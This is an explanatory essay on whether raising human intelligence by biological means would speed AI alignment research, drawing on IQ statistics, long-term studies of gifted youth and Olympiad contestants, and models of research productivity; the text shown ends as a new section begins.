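# Would Higher Human Intelligence Speed Up AI Alignment Research?

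## What the question is and how it arose

Alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. A small group of researchers and writers, several of them connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, believe this work is too hard for people of present ability. They propose raising human intelligence by biological means so that smarter people can do it. Whether smarter people would solve alignment, or solve it sooner, depends mostly on how research works, and psychologists, economists and historians of science have collected a good deal of evidence about that.

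### Alignment and capabilities

Developers build a modern AI system by training a very large network of adjustable numbers on data, rather than by writing rules for its behaviour. They nudge the numbers until the outputs score well, then test the result. Good scores in training do not settle how the system will behave in situations that the training never covered. This problem is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrased them as arguing that knowing that natural selection or training on data shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want outside that setting.

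Some alignment researchers test trained models for unwanted goals, and some try to understand how the models work internally. Others devise training methods, or work on the theory of what it would mean for a machine to have a goal and keep it as it becomes more capable.

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever their goals. It includes bigger training runs, better network designs and methods that let a system work for longer unaided. Many of the people doing it want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Capabilities research overlaps with alignment research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product. The distinction still matters because one field can progress much faster than the other.

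### IQ and standard deviations

An IQ test is a set of tasks in which people complete patterns, continue number series, define words and hold lists in memory. People who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the others, and psychologists refer to what the tasks have in common as the general factor. They use "cognitive ability" to mean what such tests measure, including the general factor.

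Test-makers give an IQ test to a large reference sample and scale the scores so that the mean is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15 points. About two thirds of people score within one SD of the mean, between 85 and 115. The bell-shaped normal curve gives the rarity of each score above that range.

| SDs above the mean | IQ | People who score this high or higher |
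|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 130 | 1 in 44 |
| 3 | 145 | 1 in 740 |
| 4 | 160 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 5 | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 6 | 190 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 7 | 205 | 1 in 780 billion |

An IQ score is therefore a rank, so someone at 150 is not 50% more intelligent than someone at 100. A gain of three SDs determines how many people a person overtakes, but not how much more they discover. The bottom rows of the table are calculated from a curve rather than measured, because no test-maker can find enough people to check a scale at one in a billion.

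Supporters of enhancement aim for quite different gains in intelligence. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), who worked on alignment for about a decade, much of it at MIRI, has the most ambitious target. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he set the goal of creating many people 7 SDs above the mean, because he thinks handling AGI will probably require solving philosophical problems that the present population could not solve in the decades available. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, and the normal curve predicts that none of them reached that level.

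His later essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) has a lower bar: he calls a gain "strong" if it is around 30 or 50 IQ points, or 2 to 3.3 SDs. (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, and X-risk for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.) Such a gain would turn an average person into a genius, or lift someone at 145 to between 175 and 195. On the normal curve, a score of 195 is about one in eight billion. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives no number, only the phrase "one or two steps beyond Einstein". Data on scientists who differ by one or two SDs are a reasonable guide to the lower of these targets but a poor one to people at 7 SDs, whom nobody has studied.

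Benson-Tilsen also uses "intelligence" to mean more than IQ. He means the ability to solve any problem where progress is limited by thinking, which includes wisdom, judgement, taste and philosophical skill. He falls back on IQ because it is easy to measure, and a trait that is hard to measure is hard to increase. So the trait that enhancement would raise overlaps only partly with the abilities that alignment may need.

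### The chain the proposal depends on

Intelligence enhancement covers any biological method that makes people, living or future, more intelligent than they would have been. Take it as given that biologists can produce gains of this size, and on roughly the timetable that supporters expect. The proposal then depends on a chain of four links:

1. Higher ability raises research output.
2. The gain reaches alignment research in particular.
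3. The gain arrives while it can still matter.
4. Faster capabilities research does not cancel it.

Ability is only one of the things that determine a researcher's output. Money, equipment, colleagues, persistence and a good choice of problem also matter, and if output behaves like a product of these factors, a shortage of any one limits what extra ability can add.

Enhanced people might not speed up alignment research. They might choose other work, a danger Benson-Tilsen himself lists, since society seldom rewards work whose payoff is distant and altruistic. Or they might choose alignment but lack some other quality it requires. One reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that about 11 million people alive have an IQ above 145 and that almost none of them are trying to do anything about AI risk, citing the mathematician Terence Tao as an example. He concluded that strategic competence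 has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Another reader objected that this figure assumes IQ norms from the richest and healthiest countries apply worldwide, but the argument would still hold with a smaller figure. Benson-Tilsen tentatively replied that this kind of competence takes high cognitive ability together with other, unidentified traits, and that people with those traits would still gain a lot from more IQ. That may be right, but it implies that higher IQ alone would not be enough.

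Enhancing children's intelligence would help only if they grew up before AGI arrived. In the comments on TsviBT's forum post *New cause area* (2026), a critic put the wait at 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen replied that 15 to 20 was possible, since the mathematician John von Neumann was doing significant work at about 20. In *The Problem*, MIRI's staff wrote that they could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and that they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. On that forecast, a child engineered today would start work at about the time such AI arrives.

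This is why supporters usually pair enhancement with a halt or slowdown in AI development. Benson-Tilsen calls a pause the top priority and describes enhancement as the way out that a pause would eventually need. He also argues that nobody should be very confident that AI timelines are short. He loosely estimates that having enhancement in 40 years instead of 50 would cut existential risk by about one percentage point.

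### Faster, or faster than capabilities

"Speeding up alignment research" can mean that the field produces more results per year than it otherwise would, or that it gains on capabilities research. Either can easily happen without the other.

Suppose alignment research has *A* units of work left and completes *a* units per year, while capabilities research has *C* units left before AGI and completes *c* per year. Alignment finishes first if *A/a* is smaller than *C/c*. Enhancing human intelligence multiplies *a* by *m* and *c* by *k*. Alignment research speeds up in absolute terms if *m* is greater than 1, but relative to capabilities research only if *m* is greater than *k*.

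Suppose, for illustration, that alignment research needs 60 more years and AGI is 20 years away. If enhancement doubles the pace of both, alignment takes 30 years and AGI takes 10. That is a large absolute gain for alignment research, but it still finishes 20 years after AGI arrives. For alignment to finish first, enhancement would have to speed it up by a factor more than three times as large as the factor for capabilities.

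Benson-Tilsen raises this point against his own cause and strengthens it. The plan he has in mind ends with an aligned AI strong enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, and building it probably requires the same capabilities advances as building the dangerous one. If *A* includes most of *C* plus the alignment work, speeding up both equally can never put alignment ahead.

Absolute speed can still be what counts. If governments stop capabilities research for a fixed period, *k* no longer matters, and alignment only has to be finished before the period ends. Much of the disagreement over enhancement is about the present value of *a*. People who think that today's researchers are making steady progress see enhancement as a multiplier on that progress, so they ask how much it would also speed up capabilities research. Those who think that *a* is close to zero, because no one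 alive can have the ideas that alignment needs, expect *m* to be enormous and consider the worry about equal speed-ups irrelevant.

### How the proposal arose

The idea took shape on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. In 2009 a contributor who posts as Roko argued there that enhancing people's intelligence would lower the risk of human extinction. Some commenters replied that smarter people might only get better at defending their errors. In *Savulescu*, a post about a lecture by the philosopher Julian Savulescu, Roko then wondered whether enhancement might matter more than programming a "friendly" AI, as an aligned AI was then called. He thought it might if super-smart AI did not arrive until 2060 or later, but noted that most of the volunteers he had asked at the Singularity Institute, MIRI's forerunner, thought there was a very significant chance it would arrive sooner.

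Wei Dai, another regular on the forum, applied the argument more directly to alignment in 2011. He thought people of present ability had a low chance of building a safe AI and a high chance of accidentally helping to build an unsafe one, so he favoured investing in cloning or embryo selection first. In *Modest Superintelligences*, he imagined many thousands of clones of von Neumann's ability working together towards one goal. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, was less enthusiastic in 2013 and suspected that the field lacked philosophical skill more than IQ.

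MIRI's leaders came to support enhancement later. In 2008 Yudkowsky had argued that delaying work on friendly AI to wait for enhancement was more likely to be useless or harmful than helpful. By 2023 he and Soares believed that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of ability and should pursue enhancement instead. Their book came out in September 2025, and on the If Anyone Builds It website they ask biotechnology researchers, funders and policymakers to get in touch. They claim only that smarter people "would have a shot".

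Benson-Tilsen has since written the fullest account of both sides, in two essays. The first, *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), sets out why enhancement should reduce the danger from AGI. As he understands Yudkowsky, the main hope is that very smart people would solve alignment, but several of his own reasons don't depend on alignment research. For example, a world full of geniuses curing diseases would have less motive to build AGI, and smarter heads of AI companies might see the danger. The second essay, published in January 2026, collects every reason he could think of why enhancement might make matters worse, chiefly by helping capabilities research more than alignment research. He still leans towards enhancement but says he is not sure.

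### What evidence could settle it

Nobody has yet produced people with strongly enhanced intelligence, so all the evidence about how well they would do alignment research is indirect. The notes for *SRG 4*, a session of a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, list as an open research question how much better a person with an IQ of 150 is at programming or genetics research than a person with an IQ of 120. Even a precise answer would describe people who weren't enhanced, and who often had good schools and helpful parents, advantages that enhancement might not bring.

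Each kind of evidence tests a different part of the chain.

- Follow-up studies track people who scored very high on tests in childhood and record what they later published, patented or discovered. They test whether ability raises research output.
- Statistical models of why a few researchers produce so much, and of how a higher average changes the number of exceptional people, put a size on that rise in output.
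- Natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a sudden death takes a leading scientist out of a field, test whether output really depends on the ablest people.
- Historical data on how much a researcher must learn before contributing bear on timing, since long training delays any benefit. Wartime projects test whether a concentration of elite scientists can solve a hard problem by a deadline.
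- Tests of judgement and forecasting tournaments test whether ability carries over to questions on which feedback is slow or poor, as it is in much of alignment.
- Accounts from alignment researchers of what holds up their work also bear on whether the gain would reach their field.
- Economic models that treat researchers and computing power as separate inputs test whether faster capabilities research would cancel the gain.
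- Results from AI systems that now do research bear on timing, because machines might supply the missing ability before any enhanced child grows up.

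## Follow-up studies of high-ability people

Psychologists and economists have more direct evidence on the first link in the chain than on the other three. Their follow-up studies start with young people and examine their outcomes 15 to 40 years later. Starting with famous scientists and estimating their intelligence would leave out equally intelligent people who discovered nothing.

### Test scores at 13 and careers at 40

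Julian Stanley of Johns Hopkins University started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) in 1971 and planned it to last 50 years. His team found most participants through the standardised tests that American schools routinely gave in seventh and eighth grade (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001). Children who scored in the top few per cent were invited to a talent search, where they sat the SAT before the age of 13. The SAT is a university entrance test that Americans usually take at about 17. Few 12-year-olds have learned all the mathematics in it, so it can distinguish between children who would all get full marks on a test for their own age. SMPY now follows over 6,000 people in five cohorts.

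Lubinski and Benbow (2021), who run the study at Vanderbilt University, compared its participants with the general population, in which under 2% of people earn a doctorate, under 1% publish a refereed paper in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and 1% obtain a patent. Participants in the bottom quarter of the top 1% in ability far exceeded these rates, and those in the top quarter did much better again.

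The average members of these two quarters are only about 11 IQ points apart. On the normal curve, the top 1% begins at an IQ of about 135, its bottom quarter ends below 137, and its top quarter begins at about 142. The 11-point gap is about a third of the smallest gain that Benson-Tilsen calls strong. The conversion to IQ is rough because SMPY selected children on SAT scores rather than IQ.

In 2016 SMPY's researchers repeated the study with children they had not recruited. Duke University had run its own talent search in the 1980s and 1990s, and 259 of the children in it had scored in the top 0.01% for their age, which corresponds to an IQ of about 156. Medical Xpress (2016), a science news site, reported that by age 40, 37% of them had a doctorate, 7.5% had tenure as college professors and 9% held at least one patent. Doctorates were at least 18 times as common as in the general population,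 and patents nine times. But SMPY's researchers count law and medical degrees as doctorates, so the 37% probably includes people who never did research.

### A whole country's conscripts

SMPY includes only high scorers, but Finland has test scores for most men because it drafts them. Over three quarters of each male cohort serve, usually at about 20, and the Finnish Defence Forces give every conscript a two-hour test of verbal, arithmetic and visuospatial reasoning. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) linked the scores of about 350,000 men born between 1961 and 1984 to census and income records and to European patent data. Of these men, 4,754 (1.3%) were inventors. The study used the visuospatial score, which comes from a test much like pattern-completion puzzles, because schooling seems to affect it least.

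After controlling for age, region and language and for parents' income, occupation and education, a man in the top 5% on IQ was an estimated 3.5 percentage points more likely to invent than a man in the fourth tenth, just below the middle. In the same analysis, having a father with a PhD added 2.8 points, and having a father in the top 5% of incomes added 0.7.

Aghion and colleagues also calculated that if every man were in the top tenth on IQ, the share of inventors would rise from 1.3% to 3.8%, while the share of doctors would nearly double and the share of lawyers would stay the same. This is the closest these studies come to a forecast for enhancement, but it assumes that IQ itself causes the difference, rather than traits correlated with it.

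The paper attributes 66% of the variation "captured by our model" to IQ, but the model captures only a small part of the variation in who became an inventor. With every factor included, its R², the share of variation a model accounts for, was 0.017, which leaves more than 98% unexplained. To divide up the explained part, the economists calculated a partial R² for each group of factors, which measures what that group adds to the rest. IQ contributed 0.008 of the 0.012 total, which is two thirds of that total but less than 1% of all the variation.

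A predictor can have a large effect on a rare outcome and still have a small R². Men in the top 5% on IQ made up 19% of the inventors. About one in 20 men in that group invented something, nearly four times the average rate, but IQ and family background alone could not have predicted which ones would.

The 66% also depends on leaving out the man's own education. *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016), a preliminary draft, included education, and education's share was then more than half. The draft also used a larger sample and a somewhat different set of family characteristics. The 2017 paper has a version with education too, in which IQ's share is even smaller than in the draft.

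| Analysis | Share of explained variation credited to IQ | Share credited to the man's own education |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 paper, without own education | 66.1% | – |
| 2016 draft, with own education | 16.8% | 81.7% |
| 2017 paper, with own education | 2.1% | 96.8% |

All three calculations can be correct. Able men get more education, partly because of their ability, and use what they learn to invent things. A model that includes both factors attributes this indirect effect of ability to education. Leaving education out probably gives a better estimate of what enhancement would do, since an enhanced child could also go on to a science degree. The shares also exaggerate how much IQ's effect falls when the model includes education. The advantage of the top 5% on IQ drops by about half, from 3.5 percentage points to 1.6, but the effect of a science PhD is so large, at 22.5 points, that every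 other factor looks tiny in comparison.

### Whether ability stops mattering above IQ 120

According to the threshold hypothesis, higher intelligence helps people do creative work only up to an IQ of about 120. Above that, success depends on other qualities. If this is true, raising the intelligence of people who would have become researchers anyway would achieve little, because many of them are probably past the threshold already.

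In the Finnish data, men in the top twentieth on IQ (above about 125) were more likely to invent than men in the rest of the top tenth (about 119 to 125), which would not be expected if ability stopped mattering at 120. Compared with men in the fourth tenth, the higher group was 3.5 percentage points more likely to invent and the lower group 2.4 points more likely, each with a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. When Aghion and colleagues plotted the rate for each percentile, the curve grew steeper towards the top, where men were five to six times as likely to invent as those in the middle.

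Everyone in SMPY's top 1% has an IQ well above 120, and the higher scorers among them still achieved more. Lubinski and Benbow conclude from their own studies and the Duke replication that "while other things matter, more ability is better".

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual competition for school pupils, probably selects from even further into the tail. Each country sends up to six contestants, who work alone on six new problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 and looked up their doctorates, publications and citations in mathematical databases. After allowing for country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications, 4.3% more citations and a one percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics PhD. A difference of one SD, or 11 points,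 therefore corresponds to roughly 30% more publications and at least 47% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ability stopped mattering above a threshold.

The gap was widest for the rarest achievements. Among people with a mathematics PhD, IMO gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of a top-ten department. That ratio rests on few cases, since only about nine of the 4,710 contestants (0.2%) won the medal, and the true ratio could plausibly be half or double. IMO scores also differ from IQ scores because they reflect years of practice and a liking for mathematics as well as ability.

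Studies of working scientists often find that ability hardly matters, partly because of range restriction, which weakens a correlation when everyone in a sample is similar. Suppose ability and research output, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.30 in the whole population.

1. Each extra SD of ability adds 0.30 SD of output on average. Ability accounts for 0.30² = 0.09 of the variance in output (the square of its SD), and everything else, such as luck, money and persistence, for the remaining 0.91.
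2. Now take a group in which ability varies half as much, perhaps because a university has already selected its members. The benefit of ability is unchanged, but its contribution to the variance falls to 0.30² × 0.5² = 0.0225.
3. Everything else still contributes 0.91, so the total variance is 0.9325 and the SD of output is its square root, 0.966.
4. The correlation within the group is 0.30 × 0.5 ÷ 0.966, or about 0.155.

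A psychologist who studied only that group would find a correlation about half as strong, even though each extra IQ point helps as much there as anywhere else. In the top 1%, where the SD of IQ is less than 5 points, the same benefit per point would give a correlation of about 0.10. Reliably distinguishing that from zero takes a sample of nearly 800 people. SMPY and the Olympiad study are large enough, but a study of 60 physicists is not.

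This arithmetic assumes that an increase in ability brings the same benefit at every level. It therefore explains how a steady benefit could look like a threshold, but can't show that the benefit is steady. The evidence on that comes from the bands, quarters and Olympiad scores, which all point against a threshold at 120.

### Family, schooling and selection

The link between IQ and inventing barely changes when brothers are compared with each other. Clever children often have well-off, educated parents, and this may explain the link. In Finland, men whose fathers had the very highest incomes were about ten times as likely to invent as men whose fathers had the lowest. Aghion and colleagues therefore compared brothers born no more than three years apart, 82,054 men in all, who had the same parents and family money and much the same upbringing. The advantage of the top 5% on IQ was 3.2 percentage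 points within families, compared with 3.5 points in the same group without the family comparison.

The result also held for brothers born within a year of each other. It did not hold for twins, but too few twins had become inventors for the economists to draw a firm conclusion from that. A more serious limitation is that the brother with the higher IQ may also be more persistent, or more interested in machines, and comparing brothers can't separate the effects of those traits from that of IQ.

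Family income did matter more for men with high IQs. Having a father in the top 5% of incomes raised a man's chance of inventing by 2.1 percentage points if he was in the top 5% on IQ and by 0.6 points if he was not. This difference lost statistical significance once the economists accounted for ability having a larger effect among men with advanced science degrees, so it probably works through education, even in a country where university is free. Such a difference would be expected if research output behaves like several factors multiplied together.

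High scorers may also publish and patent more because they attend better universities, which give them better teachers and contacts. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, grouped 1,586 SMPY participants by whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. Within each group, the proportion with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with the SAT score at 13. Lubinski and Benbow report similar findings after allowing for the quality of the university. Comparing people with equal degrees may understate the effect of ability, because less able people who earned a doctorate probably had more drive, which also helps with research.

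An Olympiad medal could help a career in the same way. In the working-paper version of *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) compared contestants who just reached the score for a medal with those who just missed it. They found no evidence that getting a medal improved later careers, so its prestige is unlikely to explain why high scorers do well.

Schooling is harder to rule out, because SMPY developed educational programmes for gifted children as well as studying them. Lubinski and Benbow (2006) describe this work in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, and they think special schooling can markedly enhance talent. Some of the later success of the children SMPY followed may therefore come from extra teaching they received because of their scores.

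In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, Agarwal and Gaule (2026) measured the effect of extra teaching in a randomised trial. Olympiad organisations in 44 countries nominated 620 students, most of them among the top 20 in their country. The economists picked half at random for an 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting, with weekly live classes and marked homework. The other half got an e-book and a study plan covering the same material. About 20 weeks after the start, the economists set everyone an exam that a mathematician had written for the trial.

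Students offered the course scored 0.16 SD higher on average than those who weren't, but about half of them did a week's work or less, and only 15% stayed active to the end. Because the offer was random, Agarwal and Gaule could separate the effect of the course from the effect of students' persistence. They estimated that a fully engaged student gained 0.66 SD. That is a large gain for four months, especially since the SD is the spread among students who are already outstanding.

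The estimate relies on the assumption that the offer had no effect on students who ignored it. About 40% of all the students skipped the exam, and the economists counted each of them as zero. The economists also co-founded the non-profit that ran the trial. Some outside confirmation comes from only 39 students who went on to compete at the IMO. Those who had been offered the course did better on the combinatorics problems but no better on the rest.

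Olympiad scores therefore partly measure training, and some of the later success of high scorers may come from good teaching. But training did not replace ability in the trial. Students who scored above the median on the entry test gained 0.25 SD from the offer of training and the rest gained almost nothing, although a difference that large could arise by chance about one time in ten. Lack of persistence limited most students. The information the economists had about students beforehand explained only about a tenth of the differences in how long they kept going, so it is hard to say whether people with higher IQs would persist longer.

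### Able people who do other work

Many able people never do research. The largest group in SMPY's published totals, 4.1% of participants, had tenure at a major research university after four decades. Another 2.3% were top executives at well-known companies, and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who joined the study at age 11, quoted these figures and the participants' totals of 7,572 refereed articles and 681 patents in his blog post *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015).

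The balance of a child's abilities has some bearing on the kind of work they later do. *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2007) followed 2,409 people who had scored in the top 1% by the age of 13. It looked at each child's total SAT score and the gap between their mathematical and verbal scores. Different patterns at 13 were associated with different kinds of creative work by middle age, either literary or scientific and technical. If the same holds for enhanced people, the abilities that enhancement raised would affect both what work they chose and how well they did it.

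Circumstances matter as well. Only about 22% of the IMO contestants went on to a mathematics PhD. Agarwal and Gaule found that, at the same IMO score, contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer mathematics publications and received 56% fewer citations than those from rich countries. Many medallists from poorer countries left no visible record. They were no more likely than others to work in another academic subject or in a prominent industry job, so moves into other research do not obviously explain the gap.

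*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) extended the work to the physics, chemistry, biology and informatics Olympiads. Of the top 100 scorers in each of these four competitions and the IMO in 2000, 58% earned a doctorate. The study also matched all past contestants against the winners of 126 major science prizes between 2010 and 2023. About one in 56 IMO gold medallists had won such a prize, compared with one in 862 alumni of the California Institute of Technology, the most successful university on this measure. IMO contestants won 82% of all the prizes that went to Olympiad contestants. Chemistry contestants won one, and the study found none won by biology contestants.

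The researchers don't know why mathematics stands out. The IMO may be a better test of general problem-solving than the other Olympiads, or mathematics may suit people who are brilliant early. If the second explanation is right, the Olympiad evidence is more relevant to the mathematical end of alignment research than to the experimental end. The same paper lists Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, three members of OpenAI's founding team, as former Olympiad contestants. Very able people go into AI, though not necessarily into alignment.

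### Differences between people and changes in one person

Enhancement would change an individual's ability, and none of these follow-up studies observed such a change. The comparison of brothers comes closest, but the brothers differ in more than IQ. The one experiment, the combinatorics course, changed what students had learned rather than their general ability, and it ended with an exam, not research.

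Some of the outcomes are also limited in number. Universities have a fixed number of tenured posts at any time, and the Fields Medal goes to at most four people every four years. Higher ability helps a person get one of these instead of someone else, so raising everyone's ability would not create more of them. Papers and patents are better measures of what a whole field would gain, though journals have limited space too.

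The evidence also covers a limited range of scores. The highest-scoring group with a known position on the scale is the Duke sample, which starts at an IQ of about 156, or 3.7 SDs above the mean. The highest scores that Benson-Tilsen hopes for are well above that. The Finnish curve was still steepening at the top, but its last band pools everyone above about 125, so a straight line, a steepening curve or a plateau above that point would all fit the data. The follow-up studies also count how much people produce, so they can't show whether someone at 195 could have an idea that no number of people at 156 would ever reach. For people who think alignment needs such ideas, that is the most important gain.

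## Why research output is so unequal

More able people produce more research on average, but even among professional researchers, most publish very little and a few publish a great deal. How much a field would gain from more able researchers depends on what causes this gap, and ability is only one possible cause.

### How concentrated output is

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers that individual chemists and physicists had published. The pattern he found, which people now call Lotka's law, is:

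authors with *n* papers = authors with one paper ÷ *n*ᵃ

The exponent *a* is usually close to 2. If 100 authors in a field have written one paper, about 25 have written two, 11 have written three and only one has written ten.

Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, reanalyzed Lotka's figures for 6,891 chemists. Lotka had estimated the exponent *a* at 1.888, which implies that 57% had published only one paper. Smolinsky got a better fit by adding a factor that halves the expected number of authors for every 40 additional papers. The most prolific authors are therefore rarer than Lotka's law predicts, although Smolinsky warned that even a small difference can appear statistically significant in a sample this large.

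The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a simpler rule in 1963: half the papers in a field come from a number of authors equal to the square root of the total. In a field of 100 people, ten would write half the papers. In a field of 10,000, 100 people, the top 1%, would write half.

Modern data do not support Price's rule. *Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026) summarises earlier work which found that the top 1% of Polish scientists wrote about 10% of the country's papers and the top 10% wrote about half. Those shares barely changed over three decades, and Kwiek found that the top 10% also wrote about half the papers across 11 European countries.

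Citations are also concentrated among a small share of scientists. Nielsen and Andersen (*Global citation inequality is on the rise*, 2021) studied 4 million authors and found that the most-cited 1% increased their share of all citations from 14% in 2000 to 21% in 2015. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) cites a 2014 study by John Ioannidis and colleagues, who found that fewer than 1% of scientists had published every year for 16 years, and that this group accounted for 87% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations.

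Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of cases accounts for a large share of the total. IQ scores and heights follow a bell curve, which is not heavy-tailed. If ability drives research output, something must turn modest differences in ability into huge differences in results.

### Shockley's product of abilities

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted eugenics, offered an explanation based on publication and patent records from Bell Laboratories and other research centres. *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (Shockley, 1957) reported that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in how fast they can speak or run a mile.

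His explanation was that a researcher must clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper. An ecologist's blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, goes through his list:

1. thinking of a good problem
2. being able to work on it
3. recognising a worthwhile result
4. deciding when to stop and write up
5. writing well enough
6. making use of criticism
7. being determined enough to submit the paper
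8. persisting with any changes the journal wants

Suppose a researcher clears the first hurdle with probability *p*₁, the second with probability *p*₂ and so on. Failure at any hurdle means no paper, so the rate of publishing is proportional to *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈. Because the probabilities multiply, a low probability at one hurdle limits how much high probabilities at the others can raise the rate.

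A product of many factors tends to have a lopsided distribution. Its logarithm is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and the sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve. So the logarithm of research output follows a bell curve, which makes output roughly lognormal. Each standard deviation up that curve multiplies output by a fixed amount.

How unequal this makes output depends on how much people differ on each factor. Suppose, for illustration, that the eight factors are independent and that a person one standard deviation above the median on any of them is 50% better at it than the median person.

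1. On a logarithmic scale, the SD of each factor is ln 1.5, or 0.405.
2. The SD of the sum of eight such factors is 0.405 × √8, or 1.147.
3. One SD of output therefore multiplies output by e^1.147, or about 3.1.
4. For a lognormal distribution, the share of the top 1% is the area under the bell curve below 1.147 − 2.326, where 2.326 is the number of SDs at which the top 1% begins. That area is 12%. The same calculation gives the top 10% a share of 45%.

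These shares are close to the Polish figures of 10% and 50%. A researcher at the 96th percentile would also publish more than fifty times as much as one at the 4th, a gap like the one Shockley reported. The match doesn't prove that the eight hurdles are the cause, since any process that produced a similar lognormal curve would give similar shares.

### What higher IQ alone would add

Someone who is 50% above average on all eight factors produces about 25.6 times (1.5⁸) as much as someone who is average on all of them. Someone who is 50% above average on one factor and average on the rest produces only 50% more. The effect of enhancement therefore depends heavily on how many factors it improves.

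| Factors improved by 50% | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 2.3 times |
| 4 | 5.1 times |
| 6 | 11.4 times |
| 8 | 25.6 times |

Higher IQ would probably help people think of problems, work on them, recognise results and write, but it is much less obvious that it would make them more determined to submit a paper or better at taking criticism. A lack of persistence held back most students in the Olympiad training trial, although they were all exceptionally good at mathematics. If IQ improves four factors out of eight by 50% each, output rises about fivefold. If it improves only one by 50%, output rises by 50%.

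The gain from improving at one of Shockley's factors also depends on where a researcher starts. The factors are probabilities, so none can exceed 1. A researcher who already succeeds at one 80% of the time can increase their output by at most 25% by improving at it, while someone who succeeds 1% of the time could increase it up to 100 times. Raising IQ would therefore help most when a researcher lacks ability, and very little when the obstacle is funding or patience. People who think nobody alive can come up with the ideas alignment needs are in effect claiming that the first factor is close to zero for everyone.

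Collaboration weakens the argument that IQ alone would achieve little. Several readers of the ecologist's post pointed out that a researcher who is bad at one step can work with somebody who is good at it. An enhanced researcher could then supply the ideas while less able but more organised colleagues get the papers finished.

Shockley's second explanation was that thinking consists partly of combining ideas, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas a person can hold in mind. Someone who can hold seven ideas can form 35 groups of three, while someone who can hold ten, or 43% more, can form 120. If research works like this, higher ability could raise output a lot without any change in persistence or writing. Publication counts can't distinguish this explanation from the eight hurdles, because both produce a lognormal curve.

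### Cumulative advantage and unequal resources

Success in research may also lead to more success. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, which he called the Matthew effect. Credit then brings grants, staff and better posts, which help the scientist publish more. Sociologists call this process cumulative advantage.

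Cumulative advantage can produce very unequal results even when quality is equal. Imagine two equally good papers with no citations. Each new reader cites one of them, and the chance of choosing a paper is proportional to its citations so far plus one. The first reader is equally likely to choose either paper, but the second is twice as likely to choose the one already cited as the other. After many readers, there is a 50% chance that one paper has at least three times as many citations as the other. Price worked out the mathematics of cumulative advantage in 1976 and showed that an inverse-square curve like Lotka's is one of its limiting cases.

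Readers' limited time probably strengthens the effect. *Bounded Rationality in Scholarly Knowledge Discovery* (2017) attributes much of the inequality in citations to the shortcuts people use to decide what to read. *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries* (Gomez, Herman and Parigi, 2022) compared the text of nearly 20 million papers and found that papers from leading countries received more citations than similar work from elsewhere.

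Scientists also differ in their resources and colleagues. Akbaritabar, Castro Torres and Larivière (2024), in *A global perspective on social stratification in science*, reconstructed the careers of 8.2 million scientists from a database of journal articles. A third of them had published only one paper. The small top group worked with authors from every other group but benefited disproportionately from these collaborations.

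Cumulative advantage can't fully explain this inequality, because it takes time to work. Kwiek and Roszka note in their literature review that it doesn't explain why scientists already differ in productivity at the very start of their careers. Some sociologists attribute those early differences to a "sacred spark", an exceptional talent or drive that a few people have from the beginning. SAT scores at 13, before anyone has a scientific reputation, also predict later papers and patents. But ability can't easily explain why the top 1% gained so much citation share between 2000 and 2015, because their own productivity and the impact of each paper did not rise. A researcher quoted in Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite* suggested that larger teams might be one reason but said that nobody had yet established this.

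If cumulative advantage explains much of the gap in output, enhanced researchers' records, such as tenured posts and Fields Medals, would make the field's gains look larger than they were. But cumulative advantage could also benefit the field by directing money and staff to slightly better researchers.

### A stable factor multiplied by luck

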